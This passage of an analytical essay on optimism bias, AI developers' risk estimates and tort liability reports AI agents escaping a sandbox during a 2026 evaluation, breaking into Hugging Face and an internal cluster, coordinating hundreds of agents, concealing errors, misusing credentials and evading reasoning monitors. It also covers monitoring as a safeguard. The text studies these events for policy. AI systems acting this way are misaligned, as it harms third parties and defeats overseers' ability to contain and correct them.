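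Optimism may also spread within an organisation. Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models people who work on a shared project and enjoy looking forward to its success, which tempts them to ignore bad news. One person's denial encourages a colleague's when it makes the project more likely to end badly for that colleague, because the truth is then more painful to face. When the denial benefits the colleague, the truth becomes easier to face. In a hierarchy, denial spreads downwards, because subordinates depend on their leaders' decisions more than leaders depend on theirs. The shuttle fits this model only in part, since NASA's managers ignored warnings together but the engineers who worked for them still estimated the risk at 1 in 100.

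Selection can make the injurer an optimist even if firms as a group have no bias. Suppose a round of the activity in the running example is worth 6 to any firm but its true cost is 9, so no firm should undertake it. Eight firms in ten judge the risk correctly, one in ten overestimates it by a factor of 2.5, and one in ten underestimates it by the same factor, which is a belief ratio of 0.4. Only a firm that underestimates the risk goes ahead, because it expects the round to cost 5.3. The chance that at least one firm goes ahead is 10 percent if one firm could undertake the activity, 41 percent if five could, and 88 percent if twenty could. Any firm that goes ahead spends too little on care, and society loses about 4.

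Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It is most serious when many firms could each create the same risk alone. A firm could protect itself by treating its competitors' refusal as evidence that it has underestimated the risk, just as a bidder at an auction should ask why everyone else offered less. But it often won't know that the others considered the activity and declined.

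This selection also complicates Franzoni's view that injurers and victims may reasonably disagree. The firms that become injurers are the ones whose risk estimates were low, while anyone can be a victim. Injurers will therefore tend to think the risk is smaller than victims do, even if everyone started with the same evidence and no one was biased, which is a reason to trust the injurer's estimate less. But a firm may go ahead because it has better precautions than its competitors, in which case its low estimate is correct.

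### Why a firm might be less optimistic

Specialist staff can correct a firm's estimate of risk if managers listen to them. Feynman found that NASA was wildly optimistic about parts of the shuttle but realistic about its computer software, which it handled far better than the engines or boosters. A separate group tested the software as a fault-finding customer would, and treated every error it found as serious. This testing had found an unexpected error only about six times in all the shuttle's programming. Yet managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests, which they thought unnecessary so late in the programme.

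Firms can also learn from experience, but slowly. Boutros and colleagues found that when the market's return fell outside the range an executive had forecast, he gave a considerably wider range the next time. But the executives were so sure of their original beliefs that their ranges remained too narrow. They could check their forecasts every year, whereas a firm with a 1 percent annual chance of a serious accident will go 30 years without one about three quarters of the time, and may come to think that the risk is zero. Such a firm can learn faster from near misses if it treats them as warnings, but NASA treated them as successes.

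Lenders and insurers can compare a firm with others and have no reason to favor its managers' views. NASA, as a government agency, had no lenders or insurers to satisfy. If it had, they could have asked its engineers as well as its managers to estimate the risk of a shuttle failure, and would have noticed that the engineers' estimate was a thousand times the managers'. Private firms often do have lenders or insurers, but these also depend on the records the firm shows them.

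### Laboratory tests of liability rules

Researchers can't easily observe how much care firms take, so they have tested liability rules in the laboratory. There are few such experiments. Standard models assume that injurers and victims respond to the same risk in the same way, but Guerra and Parisi (2022) note in *Injurers versus Victims* that nobody had tested this. Their own experiment gave the assumption qualified support.

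Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of liability rules*, found that strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both better than no liability. But subjects who faced no liability took much more care than the theory predicts, so liability increased care by much less than predicted. In *Laws and Norms*, by Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, subjects chose between actions that benefited themselves but might harm strangers. Liability made people more considerate, and strict liability seemed to have a greater effect than negligence. People may therefore take care partly because they don't want to hurt anyone, which would reduce the effect of optimism. But an injurer who thinks an accident is almost impossible has little reason to worry about hurting people.

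The experiment closest to the models of optimism is in *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (2016), by Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter. They gave 160 students in Strasbourg 80 units of money each per round, for ten rounds, and let them invest some of it to reduce the chance of an accident that would cost another player 90. If an accident happened, some students had to pay the full 90, while the others could lose only what remained of their 80. The table is calculated from Lampach and colleagues' formula for the accident probability.

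| Investment | Accident probability | Expected cost, full liability | Expected payoff, limited liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 78.1 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 59% | 72.8 | 24.8 |
| 40 | 38% | 74.1 | 24.8 |
| 60 | 22% | 79.8 | 15.6 |
| 80 | 9% | 88.4 | 0 |

A student who has to pay in full should invest 20, and one with limited liability should invest 40. The student with limited liability should invest more because spending on care reduces what they can lose, so they pay for precautions partly with money that an accident would have taken anyway. The usual claim that a judgment-proof injurer takes too little care assumes that such spending doesn't reduce what the injurer can lose. Students who knew the probabilities invested 23.4 on average under full liability and 33.0 under limited liability, as the theory predicts. But under limited liability, investing 40 rather than 20 raises the expected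 payoff by only 0.025 units, or a quarter of a euro cent, so money can hardly explain the choice. Students who cared more about fairness invested more, and they may have wanted to protect a victim whom they couldn't fully compensate.

Other students faced the same decision without knowing the probabilities, and invested about 29 under either kind of liability. Lampach and colleagues expected optimists to invest more than pessimists in this situation, because in their model an optimist may think his precautions are more effective. They measured optimism with a questionnaire and with choices between a certain loss and a gamble with unknown odds. Optimists invested slightly more, but the difference was statistically significant in only some tests, and it disappeared after controlling for the students' other characteristics.

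Students also invested more after a round in which they had an accident. Some of them knew the exact odds, which earlier accidents couldn't change. A recent accident may therefore affect how much care people take even when they learn nothing new from it.

Lampach and colleagues measured students' general optimism, but not how likely they thought an accident was. Pannequin and Ropaul, in *Self-Insurance And Liability Insurance Under Ambiguity*, tested strict liability and negligence with known and unknown accident probabilities, but they studied how much insurance people bought and how much they spent on making accidents less harmful. No published experiment seems to measure what people believe about an accident risk and then compare their care under different liability rules. Such an experiment would have to ask each subject for the probability of an accident at two or more levels of care,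 because a single estimate doesn't predict how careful someone will be.

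## Do frontier AI developers underestimate the risks of their models?

NASA's managers and engineers gave different estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle, and later flights showed whose was closer. Frontier AI developers rarely publish numerical estimates of risk, so outsiders have to infer their beliefs from the reports the developers write after accidents, the ratings they give their models and the precautions they don't take.

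### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be a long list of probabilities that a developer wrote down in advance. Suppose a developer runs 50 tests and estimates a 2 percent chance in each that the model will reach an outside system, so it should expect this to happen once. If it happens five times, the developer probably underestimates the risk, because with an accurate estimate it would happen five or more times only about 0.3 percent of the time. If it happens once, the estimate looks about right, even if the resulting accident was severe.

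As with the shuttle, we hear mostly about the failures. An accident can show that a developer made an error, but to show that the developer is biased on average, we would also need to count the tests in which no model got out.

It would also help to compare estimates of the same risk by a developer's staff and by outsiders, although a difference wouldn't show who is right. The staff may know of precautions that outsiders can't see.

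A developer's conduct is useful evidence that it underestimates risk if nothing else would explain that conduct. Skipping an expensive precaution proves little, since the firm might know the risk but expect the harm to fall on someone else. Skipping a cheap precaution that would also have protected the firm's own systems is stronger evidence.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step direction. The agents ran inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had "tested and validated this sandbox", but the agents got out. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts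 AI models and datasets, and by July 19 they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

OpenAI had also meant the agents to work separately. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

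OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5 OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. It made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

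Missing information explains some of this. The leaders who handled the July 5 alert didn't understand the significance of the messages, although another team had seen them in May. The decision on June 27 looks more like a misreading, because the responders had already linked the activity to the evaluation and still let it run. But warnings look clearer in hindsight, as they did to the students in Kamin and Rachlinski's study. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alarms turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable the advice was.

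OpenAI's omission of one safeguard is better evidence that it underestimated the risk. It already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it used them on many training runs and on most of its internal work with coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It now thinks its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI had a reason to leave out the protections in its products, which would have hidden what the models could do, but a monitor that only watches would not have interfered in that way.

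How much care a developer takes depends on how much it believes more care would reduce the risk, and the missing monitors are evidence about that belief at OpenAI. Once it had a sandbox it trusted, the company seems to have underestimated how much another layer of protection would help. Indifference to strangers can't fully explain the missing monitors, because OpenAI's own cluster was exposed too.

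OpenAI now requires these monitors when models use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The rule covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused some training and held back its largest planned run.

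Anthropic made a related mistake. An outside organisation was testing its Claude models with their cybersecurity safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. Someone had left the connection open, and in three incidents the models gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic began investigating only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense". It also admits that it had underestimated the urgency of improving its cybersecurity defences, which was "even higher than we previously believed".

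(In another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately given that model internet access, so the surprise was its behaviour, not a failure to contain it.)

Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and built a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and it now asks outside testers to verify that a sandbox is closed before each evaluation.

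Anthropic had not been complacent in general. In April its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems. By its own account, this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic could have taken precautions against that risk too.

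In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported further surprises. All involved unreleased models, which had concealed errors, misused credentials or moved files online, among other things (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). We still can't infer the rate of incidents from their number, because OpenAI was introducing a new reporting process at the time, and better reporting turns up more incidents even if nothing else changes. The two companies also aren't independent cases, because both watched their evaluations less closely than other uses of their models and so may have shared a blind spot.

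Anthropic has published a little about the successes. Its automated monitors found misconfigured sandboxes in recent internal evaluations, but no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside systems. Anthropic didn't say how likely it had considered a breakout, so we still can't assess how accurate its judgement was.

Almost everything we know about what the developers believed comes from their own accounts after the event. Wijk and colleagues didn't review OpenAI's investigation or its planned changes. A company that might be sued has a reason to describe an accident as hard to foresee, particularly if a court can punish it for consciously disregarding a risk. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to reconcile with six weeks of warnings.

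Outsiders were surprised as well. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that the incident was "far more severe than I expected" and listed five things she had been wrong about when she joined the investigation, including how many agents took part and what they were trying to do. She had less information than OpenAI, but she works on this kind of risk. An inspector who shared her expectations might also have approved the sandbox.

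### Ratings, delays and public warnings

Developers also do things that are hard to explain if they think their models are safe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by their dangerous capabilities and requires stronger safeguards for those rated High or Critical. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a more recent assessment in which OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

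These ratings measure what a model could do but not how likely its safeguards are to fail, and an accident requires both a capable model and failed safeguards. Suppose a developer correctly thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a model could attack outside systems if it got out of its sandbox, but puts the chance that the sandbox will fail at 1 percent when it is really 10 percent. The developer then estimates the risk of an attack at 0.9 percent instead of 9 percent. Its belief ratio is 0.1, even though it assessed the model correctly. OpenAI made this kind of error in July. It was running the tests because it suspected that the models were skilled attackers, but it overestimated how secure the sandbox was.

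In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A company that expected no trouble wouldn't give up the revenue. But the decision came two months after the Hugging Face attack, so it reflects OpenAI's revised beliefs rather than those it held in June. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, although it found that in some tests this model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

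Some executives say the risks are very high. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of AI going "really, really badly". A year later he warned that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet might be six to twelve months away, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

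Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas.

How much weight to give such statements is hard to know. A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to list anything that could go wrong, and it doesn't have to say how likely each problem is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the same filing as playing down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Commercial interests can also give developers a reason to emphasize danger. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says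 that many of these views are genuinely held, but that the big American developers are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Safety rules might protect them from that competition.

Even a sincere estimate of catastrophe may be a poor guide to how much care a developer will take. Amodei's 25 percent concerns the world as a whole, while a belief ratio concerns accidents that the developer itself might cause. Suppose an executive thinks a rival would probably cause a catastrophe anyway, so he puts the chance of one at 25 percent if his company spends little on safety and 24.9 percent if it spends a lot. He is very pessimistic but sees little point in spending more. He resembles Teitelbaum's complete pessimist, who takes too little care because he fears an accident whatever he does.

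### Insiders, outside experts and forecasters

The shuttle investigation could compare managers with engineers. The nearest equivalent for AI is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. According to these sources, many employees of the two companies no longer believe that the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

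That fits the NASA pattern, but the sources are anonymous and gave no probabilities, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. The companies also dispute this account. OpenAI told Mills that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold models back even when doing so is costly.

Surveys have produced numerical estimates of the risk, though those below all predate the 2026 incidents. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, some of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a forecasting tournament for subject experts and superforecasters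 (people with exceptional records at predicting events over shorter periods).

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| People working on AI risk (Bensinger) | Chance that the future is drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | 30% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
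| AI experts (Karger and colleagues) | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (Karger and colleagues) | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The people who work on AI safety gave the highest estimates, which is the opposite of what we would expect if insiders were more optimistic than outsiders. But the surveys asked different questions, and people who already think the risk is high are more likely to take a job in AI safety. They also don't set their companies' safety budgets. Executives do, and their job attracts a different kind of person. A firm that thought the danger too great wouldn't be building frontier models at all. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median was 10 percent when the question specified that humans had lost control of AI, but 5 percent when it allowed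 any cause, even though the broader event can't be less likely than the narrower one.

Outside experts can underestimate AI risk even by their own reasoning. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams et al., 2025) surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters on the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median specialist said 0.3 percent, but 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most didn't expect that before 2030, but when researchers ran the test, an OpenAI model already matched the virologists. Given their own conditional forecast, the specialists should have put the risk close to 1.5 percent, about five times their actual estimate.

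In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that one of its models would sabotage the company's work in a way that led to catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not completely negligible, and METR, an outside reviewer, broadly agreed. This suggests that, in this case at least, the company and its reviewer did not differ much, although METR relied partly on Anthropic's evidence. The estimate also can't be scored for accuracy, because "very low" could mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another, and hardly any outcome would prove either of them wrong.

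### Optimism, knowing risk-taking and competition

A developer that judges the risk correctly may still take too little care, because it might expect to pay for only a small part of the harm or fear that a safety delay will lose it customers. In the running example, an injurer with a belief ratio of 0.16 spends 1 on care instead of 4. An injurer with accurate beliefs also spends 1 if it expects victims to sue only 16 percent of the time, or if it has assets of only 4. Even an accurate injurer that pays for all the harm spends 1 if each unit of care costs it another 5.25 in lost business.

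These four injurers look the same until something changes. The table shows how much care each would then take.

| What changes | Underestimates the risk (k = 0.16) | Faces a 16% chance of suit | Has assets of 4 | Loses business by being careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Damages double to 50 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| The injurer learns the true probabilities | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
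| Victims become certain to sue | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Competitors have to be equally careful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Raising damages does little to distinguish the explanations, because three of the four injurers respond identically. A firm that doesn't respond may be unable to pay, or it may be an extreme optimist who thinks the accident can't happen. The other changes work better because each removes only one cause.

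The July incidents come closest to the third row. A company that already knew the risk would have had little to learn from them, but OpenAI and Anthropic both took expensive new precautions within weeks. This suggests that they had underestimated the risk, though other factors may also explain their response. The publicity made another accident more damaging to them, and pausing put each at less of a competitive disadvantage because both did it at once. People may also react to an accident without learning anything from it, as some of the students in Lampach and colleagues' study did.

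The evidence for competitive pressure comes mostly from what developers ask for. Anthropic wants a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down, and Mowshowitz concludes from its IPO filing that it won't slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Anthropic also warns in the filing that more safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A developer that thought its models were safe would have little reason to want everyone to slow down, unless it hoped the rules would hurt its rivals more.

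Anthropic's filing also gives some support to the idea that developers know they wouldn't bear the full cost of an accident. In it, the company says that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond what insurers can cover. Anthropic therefore understands that victims of the worst accidents might go unpaid, but this doesn't show that it spends less on safety for that reason. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills thought executives didn't appreciate the danger, while others feared that executives would put profits first.

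Several mild causes can also add up to a large shortfall in care. An injurer that sees only half the risk, expects victims to sue four times in five and loses 1.50 in business for every unit of care will also spend only 1. Learning the true probabilities would raise its care only to 1.8. A developer can therefore be clearly optimistic and still take too little care mainly for other reasons.

Better records could at least show how optimistic developers are. Anthropic already asks outside testers to check before an evaluation whether the model can escape. They could also record their estimate of the chance of an escape, first with the planned safeguards and then with one more. Over several hundred tests, comparing the first estimate with how often models escaped would show whether they underestimate the risk. Testing some sandboxes with the extra safeguard and some without it would show whether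 they also underestimate how much it reduces the risk.

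## What do the models predict if AI developers face liability?

An AI developer that underestimates a risk may also expect to escape some lawsuits, and it may not have the money to pay for the worst accidents. All three reduce the damages it expects to pay, and the reductions multiply. Let k be the developer's belief ratio, s the chance that a court holds it liable after an accident, and A the most that victims can collect, which is the harm h or the developer's assets, whichever is smaller.

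In the running example, where the accident probability is 1/(1+x), a strictly liable developer expects to pay ksA/(1+x) in damages, so it spends √(ksA) − 1 on care. Under a negligence rule, due care costs √h − 1, and the developer thinks taking less than due care will cost at least 2√(ksA) − 1. A developer that knows the standard and would have to pay for the whole accident takes due care only if ksA/h is at least 1/4.

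Thus, the less of the harm a developer can pay for, the less optimism it takes to make it violate a negligence standard. A developer that can pay for all the harm and is certain to be held liable obeys the standard even if it underestimates the risk by three quarters. If it can pay for only half the harm, it obeys only if k is at least 1/2. If it can pay for only a quarter, it obeys only if it does not underestimate the risk at all.

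Suppose an accident would cause harm of 10,000 and the developer has assets of 2,500. The optimal level of care is 99, which leaves a 1 percent chance of an accident. Under strict liability, a developer with accurate beliefs spends 49 on care, and one with k = 0.25 spends 24. Under negligence, the accurate developer is just willing to spend 99, because taking less care would also have an expected cost of at least 99. A developer that is even slightly optimistic spends only what it would under strict liability.

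When care is √(ksA) − 1, the accident probability is 1/√(ksA), so it doubles whenever ksA falls to a quarter of its value, whichever of the three factors fell. Correcting a developer's beliefs is therefore still worthwhile when the developer can't pay in full. Raising k from 0.25 to 1 halves the accident probability, as would quadrupling the developer's assets.

### Three kinds of harm

The weakest factor depends on the kind of accident. The values of k and s in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

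| Harm | Optimal care | k | s | A/h | Care under strict liability | Obeys a negligence standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and modest (h = 100) | 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Rare and large (h = 2,500) | 49 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1 | 22.7 | No |
| Larger than the developer can pay (h = 250,000) | 499 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 22.7 | No |

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes chatbots that give customers wrong prices and agents that place unwanted orders. A developer can pay for such mistakes and sees enough of them to learn how often they happen. But victims may not be able to sue. If a criminal uses AI to write malware, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. The law can also leave victims without a claim. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a hypothetical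 developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. Under existing negligence law, the customer probably can't recover from the developer, because the duty of care rarely covers purely financial losses.

When accidents are rare and large, victims have more reason to sue and can usually tell what hurt them. The developer may be able to pay, but it has little experience of accidents to help it correct its estimate of the risk, so optimism is the main problem.

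For the largest harms, the main problem is that the developer can't pay for the damage. In Noema, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, he writes, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. In the table, the harm in the last row is a hundred times that in the row above, yet the developer spends the same on care. In this model, even a developer that judged the risk correctly and was certain to be held liable would need at least $250 billion in assets for a negligence standard to work when an accident would cause $1 trillion in harm.

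### Why the form of optimism matters more for rare accidents

The developer in the earlier example has assets of 2,500 and could cause harm of 10,000. Under strict liability, different forms of optimism lead it to take very different levels of care.

| What the developer believes | Care | Accident probability | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 49 | 2% | 249 |
| A quarter of the true probability | 24 | 4% | 424 |
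| Its estimate, but with little confidence (δ = 0.75) | 24 | 4% | 424 |
| The true probability minus 10 points | 9 | 10% | 1,009 |
| Any probability of 10% or less is zero | 9 | 10% | 1,009 |

Subtracting the same amount from every probability can be harmless when accidents are common but disastrous when they are rare. In the running example with harm of 25, subtracting 10 percentage points had no effect on care, because an accurate injurer would have accepted a 20 percent risk anyway. An accurate AI developer reduces the risk to 2 percent, but one that subtracts 10 points stops at 10 percent, where it believes the risk is zero.

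A developer that ignores only very small probabilities may take more care than a realist. If it treats any probability of 1.25 percent or less as zero, it spends 79 on care because it thinks that will free it from liability. The realist spends 49 and expects to pay another 50 in damages.

In Teitelbaum's model of injurers who lack confidence in their estimates, optimists spend less than pessimists on precautions that limit the damage from an accident. This difference disappears among developers that would lose everything in any serious accident, because they have no financial reason to limit the damage. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability it expects to lose the same amount either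 way, so it chooses the more profitable release.

All these optimists will also be too willing to train and release models, even where their care is adequate.

### The law that applies now

In the United States, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to Ramakrishnan. Product liability might apply too, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung point out that the duty of care covers how developers build and store their models as well as how they release them. That matters for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test, because product liability generally concerns products that a company has sold or distributed.

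The first large group of suits concerns chatbots. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenage boy who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and alleges that its chatbot encouraged him. At least seven more suits against the company were filed on a single day that November. Another suit alleges that a chatbot validated a man's delusions about his mother, whom he then killed. In response to the Raine complaint, OpenAI said it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a similar suit against Character.AI, and the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four others.

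These cases involve terrible harm to individuals, but a large developer can afford the damages. They may raise s and k for this type of harm by showing developers that families will sue and that their chatbots can cause it. They provide little evidence of what would happen after an accident that hurt thousands of people at once.

American legislators have mostly responded to the same type of harm. California now bars defendants from blaming the autonomy of an AI system, and it lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Bills in Michigan and Florida would let minors sue chatbot companies. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would create a broader federal right to sue AI developers, based on product liability. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the common law influence many courts, says it is drafting principles on civil liability for AI.

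The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further by explicitly treating software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. These rules raise s. Unless a member state removes the defence, a developer can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, but not by showing that it sincerely believed its model was safe.

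The directive does not address insolvency, though. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not have helped a company such as Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive and that the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

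Van der Merwe and his co-authors see tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees. He wants courts or legislatures to impose strict liability on frontier AI by treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. He argues that training frontier models is still uncommon, so the key issue under American law is whether it creates a highly significant risk even when the developer takes reasonable care. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous capabilities will soon be common, which would make it hard to meet the requirement that the activity be unusual. (Shavell considers that requirement a fundamental error in the law.)

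Strict liability alone can't deter harms that the developer couldn't pay for. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages for accidents that did limited harm but could have been far worse. In his hypothetical example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces patients into taking part, and some of them become ill. The patients can sue and the developer can pay them, but when it released the system, it couldn't have been sure that any misbehavior would be so limited.

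Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the developer to pay for. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total loss expected from the developer's conduct in cases where victims can collect. E_P measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. E_P is 1 if halving the chance of the injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it would reduce that risk by only 10 percent. E_A is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

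To test the proposal, suppose a developer's system fails with probability 1/(1+x). Of every 100 failures, 99 are near misses that cause harm of 100, and one is a catastrophe that causes harm of 990,000. The average failure causes harm of about 10,000, so optimal care is 99. The formula adds punitive damages of 10,000 for each near miss.

| Rule | Care if k = 1 | Care if k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strict liability, assets of 2,500 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
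| With punitive damages, assets of 2,500 | 49 | 24 |
| With punitive damages, assets of 10,000 | 99 | 49 |

Under ordinary strict liability, the developer loses 100 after most failures and all 2,500 of its assets only after a catastrophe. Punitive damages take all its assets after any failure, so care rises about fivefold. The developer does not need assets anywhere near 990,000 for this to work.

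The proposal also corrects for part of the developer's optimism. N is the harm that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have expected, so it doesn't matter if the developer thinks a catastrophe is impossible. But the developer still uses its own estimate of how often its system will fail, and at k = 0.25 its care remains well below the optimum. A developer certain that its sandbox will hold expects no near misses and ignores the threat of damages.

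The result depends on how courts measure C_T. Weil suggests looking at the compensable harm the system has actually done. In the example, a developer that spends 99 on care has a 1 percent chance of failure, so N is 99. If a near miss follows and the court divides by the actual harm of 100, the award is only 99. The award reaches 10,000 only if the court uses the harm expected beforehand, which accounts for the 99 percent chance that nothing would go wrong.

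Punitive damages of 10,000 are also a hundred times the plaintiffs' loss. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be constitutional. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview by Daniel Filan, Weil notes that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, which a sincere optimist might lack.

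Even a tiny risk of extinction would produce an enormous damages award. Filan mentions that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion, not counting future generations. Weil believes that current insurance policies reach only about $10 billion.

A developer could also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. In the example with assets of 2,500, this would cut its expected damages per failure from 2,500 to 25, although almost all the danger would remain. Weil acknowledges this problem in the interview and accepts that society will need other tools for catastrophes that give no warning. Some risks may be of this kind, and a liable developer would have little reason to look for them.

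Filan also asks whether liability would work on developers that think the risk is low. Weil concedes that it might not, and proposes requiring insurance so that the developer has to convince a more cautious insurer that its system is safe. He argues that even with widespread disagreement about the risk, liability requires less of the government than regulation, because a regulator must know which precautions to require as well as how large the danger is.

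### The case for negligence

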